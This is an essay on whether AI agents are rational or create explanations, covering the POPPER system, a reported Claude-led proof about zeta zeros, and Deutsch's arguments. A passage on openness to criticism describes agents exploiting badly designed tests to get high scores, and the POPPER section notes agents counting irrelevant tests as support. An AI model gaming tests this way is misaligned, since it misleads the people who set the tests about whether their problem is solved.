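Outside mathematics there is usually no proof to check, so criticism means comparing predictions with data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system for doing this. One example in the paper is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use to signal to each other.

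POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that there is no such link. One agent works out something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of it. This agent sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on how it will come out. A second model, the relevance checker, throws out tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent then writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true.

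Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. With a significance threshold of 0.1, five independent tests of a true null hypothesis have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. To control this, POPPER converts each p-value into an "e-value", which in the ZAP70 example is 1/(2√p), and multiplies the e-values together. If the null hypothesis is true, the product averages at most 1. Because the product is never negative, it can then reach 10 at most a tenth of the time. POPPER therefore rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which limits the chance of a false rejection to 10 per cent. This limit holds even if POPPER decides after each test whether to continue.

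In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and an e-value of about 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third gave no p-value, and the fourth raised the product to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

Huang, Jin and colleagues measured the false-positive rate by shuffling the data to remove any real link. They aimed for a rate of at most 10 per cent.

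| Hypotheses | False positives | True hypotheses accepted | False positives without the relevance checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields, including sociology and economics) | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

The last column shows how an agent can pass an experimental test without solving the problem. It can run a sound test of something irrelevant, get a significant result and count it in favour of the hypothesis. The mathematical guarantee assumes that each test follows from the null hypothesis, and POPPER leaves that judgement to a language model. The checker rated 85 per cent of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers passed 77 per cent. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2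 even with the checker running. The researchers found that misread p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, at 36 per cent, while fabrication by the model caused under 1 per cent.

Nine biologists and statisticians also did the interleukin-2 task. They took almost ten times as long as POPPER and had similar error rates, although nine people are too few to reveal a modest difference in accuracy.

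Like any analysis of existing data, POPPER's tests may also fail to distinguish causation from correlation. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, points out that if X and Y vary together, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and observations alone may fit all three equally well. To tell them apart, someone has to change X and see what happens to Y. Huang, Jin and colleagues designed POPPER so that it could request new laboratory experiments, but their trials used databases.

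The POPPER system is less Popperian than its name suggests. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theories. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis instead, and treats success as support for the theory. If it fails to refute the null hypothesis, it records the theory as unvalidated, not as refuted. This is a more careful form of ordinary significance testing. Popper denied that passing a test makes a theory more probable, so he would not have accepted POPPER's conclusion. The system is still useful, because scientists often want to know whether an effect exists.

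### The zeros of the zeta function

In the summer of 2026 an agent combined several of these kinds of criticism while working on a serious mathematical problem. The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points, whose positions determine how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a vertical line called the critical line. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros lie on it.

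Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude, its language model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026), whose argument Claude found and wrote, adds that 106 ideas survived review as consistent fragments. Claude classed these as known theorems in new words, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing, and near tautologies. An idea can survive criticism by claiming very little, which is why Popper wanted conjectures to be bold.

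Sumner told Claude to try again. Claude spent the next day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the same model. Anthropic reports that two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. One of the two successful subagents was originally trying to bound a different quantity. It found that its planned approach didn't work, reversed the calculation, and got a result about the proportion of zeros on the line.

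The first version of that argument starts with N zeros, s of them on the line and the rest in p mirror-image pairs off it. If no zero is repeated, s + 2p = N. The subagent built a matrix from the zeros and examined its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, as does each pair off the line, so there are at most s + p positive eigenvalues. It follows from known facts about primes that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality, at least N²/(4N/3) = 3N/4 of them must then be positive. So s + p is at least 3N/4, which means that p is at most N/4 and s is at least N/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line.

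Claude first commented that this was probably wrong, since mathematicians had taken about eighty years to reach 41.6 per cent. It assigned three reviewers, none of which saw the others' work, and told each to look for a particular kind of mistake. One tried the argument on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to have zeros off the line. If the argument had placed more of those functions' zeros on the line than are there, it would have been wrong. No reviewer found a fatal error. A fourth repaired some approximations, and another agent, which had seen only the statement of one central formula, proved it again in two ways.

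A new subagent then replaced the standard inequality with a sharper one, which raised the bound from a half to two thirds. A better test function raised it to 67.2 per cent. Two more reviewers independently proved the sharper inequality and looked for counterexamples in 100,000 random cases. Claude then wrote that further checking by copies of itself would add little and that the argument needed a human number theorist.

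Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the proof and took responsibility for it. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean version. Alpöge and Furman say this version guards against the tricks mentioned above. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's public mathematics library, its main theorems have no extra hypotheses, and its proofs rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

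Claude's review missed an earlier result. A subagent had searched the literature and credited one of the main ingredients to Baluyot and three co-authors, but Aryan had already proved an important case of it. On 13 August, three days after the announcement, Anthropic replaced the paper with a version containing more historical context, and its post now credits Aryan as well. Lean could not have caught the omission, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

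The best independent check came from outside Anthropic. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, replaced Claude's whole matrix argument with a single inequality, so a mistake in that argument could not have carried over into his proof. He got the same percentage and proved two further estimates. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he had given up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours and gone back to the work it drew on. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) later derived the bound from two older papers, and raises the question of whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did.

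Information about how Claude worked comes mainly from Anthropic, which has a stake in how that work is perceived, but readers can accept the theorem without trusting Anthropic.

### Coherence

Finding errors is part of being rational, but philosophers disagree about what else it takes. One standard is coherence, which requires a person's beliefs and preferences to fit together. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the weather. Preferences can also be incoherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with.

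Tsui's experiment is a test of coherent belief because it tests whether a model treats the same claim in the same way wherever it appears. The fourteen models mostly did not, like a person who corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a colleague's email but leaves it in her own, which would seem careless at best. The problem also appeared outside mathematics, where the models had an average blind spot of 63 per cent on tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. The blind spot was 41 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model in 2025.

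On a more charitable interpretation, the models may not have believed the mistake. Tsui wrote it into their replies, and continuing a text is not obviously the same as believing it. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs at all, but we can assess their coherence without settling that, by checking whether a model's acceptance of a claim depends on things irrelevant to the claim's truth. In these models, it depended on whether the claim appeared in the user's message or in the model's reply.

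These results concern only claims. Preferences are harder to test because a model's answers vary from run to run. It may choose tea in one run and coffee in the next, but that doesn't show that its preferences are cyclic. A fair test of whether they are incoherent would have to repeat each choice many times and vary the order of the options.

### Responsiveness to reasons

Coherence is not enough for rationality. Someone who believes the moon landings were fake can make all his other beliefs fit by deciding that every astronaut, engineer and radio operator was in on the plot. But he does not respond properly to the evidence. On another standard, a rational thinker believes and acts as the available reasons support, and revises both beliefs and actions when those reasons change.

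By this standard the models of 2023 did badly. A request to review an answer is not evidence that the answer is wrong, but GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers after such a request. Tsui's later result is more mixed. The word "Wait" does not indicate where a mistake is, or whether there is one, but after it the models found many mistakes that they had been missing. The reason to make each correction was already in the text, and the models could respond to it, but whether they did depended on a cue that was not itself a reason. People need such cues too, which is one purpose of checklists. *First Try Matters* found that models reflect more on easier problems, which is harder to excuse because difficulty is a good reason to check.

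The zeta run is a less formal test. At the start of the second session, Sumner encouraged Claude to take "a big leap of faith" in its abilities. Claude replied that a proof either survives refereeing or doesn't, and that "confidence is not an input to that". This is the right answer to the question of what to believe. Sumner pressed further, and Claude agreed to work at full strength as long as it could report honestly whatever survived. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past its initial scepticism.

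Encouragement is not evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can bear on whether an attempt is worth making, especially if the model has learned to underestimate itself from older texts about the limits of AI. Claude kept the question of whether the hypothesis is true separate from the question of whether to try, at least in what it wrote. But this was only one run, and nobody ran the same search without the encouragement, so the size of its effect is unknown.

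### Openness to criticism

Popper himself, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), described rationalism differently, as a readiness to listen to critical arguments and learn from experience. On this view, a rational person may hold beliefs without good support, provided she exposes them to criticism and gives them up if they fail. But he thought an argument only persuades someone who already takes arguments seriously, so argument alone can't make anyone a rationalist. He concluded that rationalism rests on a kind of faith in reason.

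His student William Warren Bartley thought this conceded too much, because rationalists who begin with an act of faith can hardly object when other people begin with a different one. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley proposed that rationalists hold their starting point open to criticism instead of trying to justify it, and do the same with all their other beliefs, including their standards of criticism. One objection is that nobody can criticise everything at once, because any criticism has to use some logic. Bartley accepted that arguing presupposes a minimum of logic, but thought a person could still hold every other standard open to revision.

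Claude did fairly well by Popper's original standard. It looked for errors in its own best result, gave its reviewers specific ways to refute that result, and asked for a critic unlike itself. Bartley's extension is harder to satisfy. Claude applied standards of proof it had learned in training, and nothing in the run required it to question them.

Arguably, an agent cannot be rational in Bartley's sense if other people choose its goals and its tests. Thomas's distinction between following policies and authoring them supports this. An agent that follows policies can select actions to meet an objective, while one that authors policies can create, change or delete its own objectives. Thomas thinks general intelligence requires both abilities, because an agent that can't revise its objectives can't correct the errors in them.

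The obvious reply is that human scientists also inherit their goals and tests, so if inherited standards ruled out rationality, no human would be rational either. Riemann posed the problem that Lamzouri works on, and Lamzouri learned from other mathematicians what counts as a proof. Referees decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, and funders often decide which questions get attention. Even curiosity is partly a product of evolution.

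This reply is incomplete but correct, because Bartley's test concerns what a thinker can do with a standard, not where the standard came from. Human scientists sometimes change their standards. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. According to Live Science, confidence in the proof grew only gradually. Mathematicians had inherited the standard that people check proofs, and they revised it after arguing about it.

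Agents can change their methods and intermediate goals. Claude's subagent dropped its original problem when it found a better one, and Claude declined to describe its fragments as progress even though its user wanted a proof. An agent can also write a good criticism of the score its developers use to train it, but the training will still reward whatever raises that score unless a person reads the criticism and acts on it. A human scientist may also need to persuade others before a standard changes, but she can refuse to apply it in the meantime, or work on something else.

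The cheating that Tao describes is the clearest failure of openness to criticism. An agent that gets a high score by exploiting a badly designed test has found an error in the test, as a critic should. A rational inquirer would report the error, but the agent uses it, and the people who set the test may go on believing that the agent has solved their problem.

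## Whether artificial agents can create explanations

An agent can give a correct answer that passes every check without anyone knowing why it is correct. Deutsch thinks that people can explain why an answer is correct, but that no machine can yet. His argument depends on what he means by a good explanation.

### Demeter and the tilt of the Earth

Deutsch's favourite example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades carries Persephone off to the underworld, and a bargain makes her return there for part of every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves, and nothing grows. The myth accounts for winter and predicts that it will come every year.

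The Greek myth that Demeter causes winter is a bad explanation because people can change it so easily. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two ways to change it. A storyteller can replace Demeter with another god and keep the same prediction, or can change the story to fit different facts. The Greeks did not know that the southern hemisphere has its summer during their winter. If they had found out, they could have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from her to the south.

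The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbit and points the same way all year. The northern hemisphere therefore leans towards the sun in June and away from it in December. At 50 degrees north, about the latitude of Prague, the noon sun is 90 − 50 + 23.4 = 63.4 degrees above the horizon at the June solstice and 90 − 50 − 23.4 = 16.6 degrees at the December solstice. When the sun is lower, its light spreads over more ground, and the energy per square metre is proportional to the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon. Ignoring the atmosphere, the ground gets about three times as much energy at noon in June as in December.

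Hardly any of the axial-tilt explanation of the seasons can be changed. Astronomers can measure the angle of the tilt from the stars, without looking at the weather, and the rest follows from geometry. Any tilt gives the two hemispheres opposite seasons, so if both had winter at the same time, nobody could save the explanation by adjusting it.

Deutsch uses *reach* to mean the range of cases that an explanation covers, including cases its author never considered. The axial tilt explanation of seasons also implies that the sun stays up all night in the Arctic at midsummer, and that Mars, with a tilt of about 25 degrees, has seasons too. Deutsch thinks explanations have reach because they are hard to vary. People who can't adjust an explanation's details also can't choose what it implies about a new case.

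A simple explanation can still be very easy to vary. Elton notes that Deutsch uses "Demeter did it" as an example.

### Deutsch's case against present machines

Deutsch made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He accepts that a machine could think. He argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, with enough time and memory, to emulate anything a physical object does. A brain is a physical object, so some program, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), must have all the abilities of a person.

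Deutsch thinks the most important ability is creating new explanations. In his view, this is what makes something a person, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Apes can copy useful behaviour from one another, but he says they never understand what it is for.

Deutsch follows Popper in denying that explanations can come from outside, through observation or instruction. Nobody has ever seen space-time curve, so nobody could have derived the idea from a record of falling apples. Somebody had to guess it and then look for faults in the guess. Deutsch therefore thinks it is hopeless to build an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. Nobody knows how people come up with explanations, and programmers will not know what to program until philosophers work that out. Velthoven and Marcus quote his remark that expecting an AGI without this understanding is like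 expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

He adds that only one idea may be missing, because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, even though their DNA differs only slightly.

This last point raises a difficulty for the rest of the argument. Evolution, by variation and selection, produced creatures that explain things, so an explainer can arise without anyone first understanding how explaining works. Training a neural network is also a search that nobody directs towards explanation as such. Deutsch could reply that evolution took billions of years and, as far as anyone knows, produced such a creature only once. That is a good reason not to count on a repeat, but it does not show that one is impossible.

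Deutsch wrote "Creative Blocks" ten years before ChatGPT. A summary of one of his talks, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claims that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. "Creative Blocks" suggests why he might say so. Developers want an AI that keeps to their constraints, and Deutsch thinks a mind that couldn't break its constraints would lack creativity. In a September 2025 interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he still contrasted real understanding with pattern matching.

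### The exchange with Sam Altman

In the same month, Deutsch had to say what would change his mind. On 24 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford.

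Altman told the newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025).

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes, with some cuts, a hypothetical case that Altman put to Deutsch. In it, a future model, "GPT-8", has worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. The model can also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them, but it still looks like a language model producing output. Altman asked whether that would make it an AGI. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

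Altman's example included the two things Deutsch cares about, a new explanation and a choice of problem. Deutsch did not concede that any existing model had come close to doing what the example describes, or that more training would produce one that did. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He argues that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, which is different from turning a prompt into an output.

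Even so, his answer implies that being a language model does not disqualify a system, since it allows that GPT-8 could qualify as an AGI. It also implies that people could recognise an AGI by what it had done, before anyone had the philosophical theory that he thinks its builders need.

However, the story would need checking, because a language model could easily invent a plausible account of a discovery it had reached in some other way. A full record of the model's work would be better evidence, but for the unit distance proof, the outside mathematicians had only an edited record.

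Choosing one's own problems also seems to matter less for creating explanations than for being a person in Deutsch's sense. A doctoral student may get her problem from her supervisor and still explain something nobody had understood before. A machine could likewise produce a real explanation without choosing its own problems.

### Whether machine learning is induction

Some writers who share Deutsch's philosophy argue that the method of machine learning rules out explanation. Velthoven and Marcus say that a model in training assigns a statement a higher probability when the data agree with it, but Popper denied that agreement with data makes a statement more probable. They compare AI to physicists who calculate the results of quantum experiments and refuse to ask what is going on. In their view, AI can help scientists as a calculator does, but it does not formulate explanations.

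*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) adds that a trained network is one more phenomenon that needs explaining. Habaraduwa illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation with the asteroid Ceres. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi observed it 22 times before losing it in the glare of the sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an equation with six unknowns to these observations and predicted where Ceres would reappear. Habaraduwa considers this mere prediction and says that Kepler's laws of planetary motion provide the explanation.

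Gauss took the form of his equation from Kepler's laws, so he needed only a few observations. Kepler had found those laws largely by fitting curves to Tycho Brahe's measurements. Fitting curves did not explain why planets follow the laws, but it gave Newton the laws that he later explained.

Elton's evidence is more direct, because it concerns how learning systems fail outside their training data. One program played the video game Breakout better than people but failed when researchers moved the paddle up by 3 per cent. Another, which Elton had worked on, was trained on explosives and propellants and then predicted that a sugar would be highly explosive. He concluded that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation. But these were narrow systems from 2020 or earlier, and the errors of a program trained only on explosives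 are weak evidence about what a program trained on chemistry textbooks could do.

Nielson and Elton challenge the premise that machine learning is inductive. If Popper was right that nobody can derive general theories from observations, then machines cannot be doing it either. They argue that deep learning is two loops of trial and error, one inside the other. The inner loop measures the network's error, works out which small changes to its internal numbers would reduce it, makes them, and repeats. The outer loop changes the settings that govern this process, such as the size of each change, and runs the inner loop again. On this description, a network learns by trial and error, as Campbell's paramecium does.

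Elton changed his mind about whether deep learning is inductive. In his 2020 paper, he called it "inductive" and contrasted it with Popperian conjecture, giving science and evolutionary algorithms as examples of conjecture. A year later, he and Nielson described deep learning as evolutionary, but they still said that statistical models have no reach. For example, even a good random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have been entirely white, so a model fitted to it would not have predicted the black swans in Australia.

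One of Nielson and Elton's own examples suggests that the label matters less than either side thinks. A computer can fit a straight line to data by trial and error, moving it a little at a time, or by solving a set of equations directly. Nielson and Elton count only the first method as evolutionary. Yet both methods give essentially the same line, which explains the data equally well whichever method found it. So classifying the method that produced a model is not enough to tell whether the model explains anything.

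How a system learns is also different from what it does afterwards. Natural selection doesn't explain anything, but it produced some animals that do. Similarly, a language model may learn by adjusting numbers to predict text and then, while working on a problem, propose ideas and reject them. OpenAI's model did this with the unit distance problem, and the details of its construction are hard to vary. If the number field stays fixed, for example, the construction gives only Erdős's old bound. This is a counterexample to the general claim that systems trained on data never produce anything hard to vary, though a defender of Deutsch could say that mathematics is a special case, or that the model borrowed the parts of its construction from people.

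### Error-centric intelligence

Thomas's 2025 proposal for "error-centric" intelligence also builds on Popper and Deutsch, but it is more specific about what is missing. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. Such knowledge must come from conjecture and criticism, support reasoning about interventions, and explain what people observe through mechanisms they don't observe. Thomas defines competence as the ability to use this knowledge. By these definitions, a language model may be very competent but not very intelligent.

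The argument turns on a system's *hypothesis space*, the set of all the hypotheses it can form. For a language model with a fixed design, vocabulary and maximum length of text, Thomas writes this set as

H = { p_θ : θ ∈ Θ }

Here θ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts, Θ for all the values they can take, and p_θ for the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. Training moves the model from one member of H to another but adds no members to H. If every member of H makes the same mistake, training cannot remove it, and Thomas calls such an error unreachable. For example, a system that can represent only correlations cannot represent what would happen if somebody intervened, so it may never learn which correlations are misleading, however much data it collects.

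On this account, models lack the ability to detect that their hypothesis space is inadequate and change it, for instance by introducing a new variable or a new kind of cause. Thomas says engineers can change a model's hypothesis space, but the model cannot do so itself.

The formula supports a weaker conclusion than this. Each member of H assigns probabilities to text, and text can express any theory that a physicist can write down, including one with new variables, just as Einstein described relativity using the existing alphabet. People cannot change the basic design of their brains either, so if a fixed design ruled out new explanations, people could not produce them.

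Thomas's argument about lasting learning is stronger. A human scientist changes with each thing she learns, but a model's parameters θ normally stay the same while it is in use, so whatever it works out in one session is lost unless someone, or the agent itself, writes it down.

Thomas also offers a reason why language models seem to create knowledge when they don't. In a long conversation, the human asks the searching questions, notices mistakes, and decides which ideas to pursue. She may then publish the successful conversation and forget the others. So the intelligence the model appears to have belongs to her.

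This is probably true of many conversations, but it doesn't fit the zeta function run well. Sumner contributed encouragement, while Claude and its subagents proposed the ideas and found the faults in them. Thomas's point about selection still applies, because companies have more reason to announce a model's successes than its failures.

### Measuring "hard to vary"

These arguments assume that people can tell whether an explanation is hard to vary. In *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, the blogger sweetlyrational objects that there is no procedure for deciding this. Someone who calls an explanation hard to vary may simply have failed to imagine a change that wouldn't spoil it. The blogger also repeats the charge that the criterion is circular, because judging whether a changed version still explains the facts requires already knowing what explaining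 is.

Elton proposed two measures in 2020. One counts how many different models fit the same data equally well. Suppose the data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The only straight line through both is y = x. But every curve of the form y = x + cx(x − 1) also goes through both, for any number c, because the extra term is zero at each point. At x = 2 the line gives 2, while the curves give 2 + 2c, which can be any number. If the value observed at x = 2 is then 5, the line is refuted, but the formula for the curves still fits, with c = 1.5. The formula is like the Demeter myth because it can be adjusted to fit whatever is observed.

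The example also shows a weakness in the measure, because the line looks hard to vary only when compared with other straight lines. Elton acknowledges that one has to limit the alternatives somehow, since enough changes can turn any explanation into any other. He knew of no easy way to do the count for large neural networks.

His other measure is how much a model has to change to fit new data, defined as the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that reproduces the new data. No general method can calculate that length, so he suggests approximating it. Both measures also treat explanations and predictive models alike, as functions from inputs to outputs. They could show that y = x fits well and leaves little freedom, but not whether anyone knows why y equals x.

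The lack of a measure is a gap, but people can still make useful comparisons without one. Anyone who doubts that the tilt explanation is hard to vary can propose a variation for others to test. The variations might all fail only because the doubters lack imagination. Popper thought that every surviving theory is in that position, and that the remedy is more criticism. Artificial agents could help by producing many variations.

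### Telling an explanation from a correct answer

The blogger thinks Deutsch could always dismiss a machine's explanation as mimicry. Deutsch's answer to Altman suggests otherwise, but quantum gravity is a very demanding test. A more modest test would examine what people can do with the machine's output. The output should identify what causes the result, and it should stop working if critics change its details. It should also lead to correct answers about new cases, especially about the effects of interventions. The machine deserves credit only if the explanation was not already in its training material or in the question.

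POPPER, the 2025 system for checking hypotheses, did not produce an explanation by this test when it accepted that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. It reported strong statistical evidence for a link, but the same data would have given the same e-values whatever mechanism had produced them.

Immunologists have an explanation of how ZAP70 affects interleukin-2 production. When a receptor on the surface of a T cell recognises a foreign fragment, the protein that ZAP70 encodes attaches to the receptor and passes a signal along a chain of other proteins, which switches on the gene for interleukin-2. This implies that without working ZAP70, the receptor can't start production, but drugs that act further along the chain still can. Cells from patients born without working ZAP70 behave this way, which POPPER's result gives no reason to expect.

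Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several agents built on its Gemini models, did better in early 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why certain genetic parasites are found in so many species of bacteria. These parasites make their own protein shells but take their tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which cells a particle can enter. The system's leading hypothesis was that the parasites use tails from many viruses and so can enter many kinds of host. Penadés's group had already reached the same conclusion in experiments it had not yet published.

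That is an explanation, though a modest one. If the parasites could use the tails of only one virus, the explanation would not account for their spread. It also implies that a parasite with a new tail can enter a species it couldn't enter before, and the group's experiments confirmed this.

It is harder to say how much of the explanation the system created. Penadés's group had already reported in 2023 that the parasites take their tails from viruses, so only one further step was missing. The researchers also chose the question, and could recognise the answer because they already knew it. A better test would use a question that nobody can yet answer and count the system's wrong hypotheses along with the right one. Altman's example meets the first condition, because no physicist has a tested theory of quantum gravity for GPT-8 to copy.

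## The argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained

Deutsch thinks that if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity, people could come to understand it, because they are universal explainers. In his view, an artificial mind that creates explanations would also be a universal explainer, so it could not have ideas that people were unable to understand. His argument starts from the theory of computation.

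### Universal computation

In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a human clerk can work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He replaced the clerk with an imaginary machine that has a table of rules and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's internal state determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which state it enters next.

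Such a machine can, for example, add 1 to a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

This machine can only add 1, and a machine that multiplies needs a different table. But a table of rules is text, so we can write it on a tape next to the number it should work on. Turing designed a single machine that reads such a table, looks up the rule that applies, carries it out and repeats. It can do whatever any machine of this kind can do, although its own table never changes, so it is called universal. We now call the table on its tape a program. A laptop is universal in the same sense, except that its memory is finite.

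Extra hardware can make a universal machine faster, but it doesn't let the machine compute any more functions. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, observes that computer designers quickly reach universality, as long as memory is in effect unlimited. Even a quantum computer computes the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as Turing's machine, though it does some tasks faster. Some universal machines need only a few dozen rules, which a patient person could follow, so a person with enough paper and time can compute anything a computer can.

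### Deutsch's argument in steps

The most compact version of the argument comes from Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. All thinking is a form of computation, he writes, and any universal computer can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

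1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
3. Understanding is something that a program can do.
4. A human with external memory, such as paper or a computer, is universal in the relevant sense.
5. Therefore, a human can understand whatever an artificial mind can understand.

If every possible mind is a physical object, the same reasoning covers extraterrestrials, and humans can understand whatever any mind at all could explain.

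The claim that computers can simulate any physical process goes further than the Church-Turing thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2002), the thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, roughly anything a clerk could do by rote. It leaves open whether a brain or a star does something that no Turing machine could. The entry says that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis.

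Deutsch's 1985 principle covers brains and stars. He presented it as an empirical principle that, like the conservation of energy, no single observation could refute but a well-tested theory might contradict. Strictly speaking, classical physics contradicts it, because a classical object has a continuous range of states and a machine with finite input cannot represent them all exactly. Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if the universal machine is a quantum computer.

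Deutsch has since described this result in stronger terms. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of "Creative Blocks" on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that he "proved it using the quantum theory of computation". The 1985 paper claims only that the principle is consistent with what physicists knew about the interactions in nature. Nobody can yet derive the principle from the complete laws of physics, because there is no tested theory of quantum gravity.

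This gap weakens the argument only slightly. An artificial mind that runs on ordinary chips is already a program, so we don't need new physics to know that another computer could run it. The principle matters more for human minds, because it gives us a reason to think that a computer could reproduce every process human understanding depends on.

Mathematicians have proved that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. In a 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch accepted that some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that no computer could simulate the whole universe, partly because it would have to simulate itself. He insisted that such limits are different from limits on which programs a machine can run at all.

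Deutsch thinks a program can understand things because brains do, and a program could do whatever a brain does. Simulated understanding might not be understanding if it is like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation is a calculation. Understanding is more like calculation if it consists in what someone can do with an explanation, as in the case of Euler's primes. A program that could do the same things would understand in this sense, whether or not it was conscious.

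### Running a language model by hand

The argument is weakest where it calls a human with paper universal "in the relevant sense". The problem is easiest to see if we imagine a woman running a language model by hand.

Her model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is dense, so it uses all of them to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, such as multiplying 0.3 by 1.2 and adding the result to a running total. A token therefore takes about two trillion operations, and at one operation a second she would need about 63,000 years to produce it. Listing the parameters at a thousand to a page would take a billion pages.

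At the end of each round she has a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and she uses the scores to choose the next token. Suppose the model is writing the unit distance proof in Hungarian, and she knows neither Hungarian nor number theory. If she makes no mistakes, she will eventually have written a correct proof. But she might not know that it is a proof, and she could not put it in other words or say why the construction fails if the number field stays fixed.

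A person who carried out a language model's computation by hand could produce an explanation without understanding it. More speed or paper would not help. Even at a trillion operations a second, she would finish a token every two seconds and still see only arithmetic. Computational universality alone therefore does not establish Deutsch's conclusion that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

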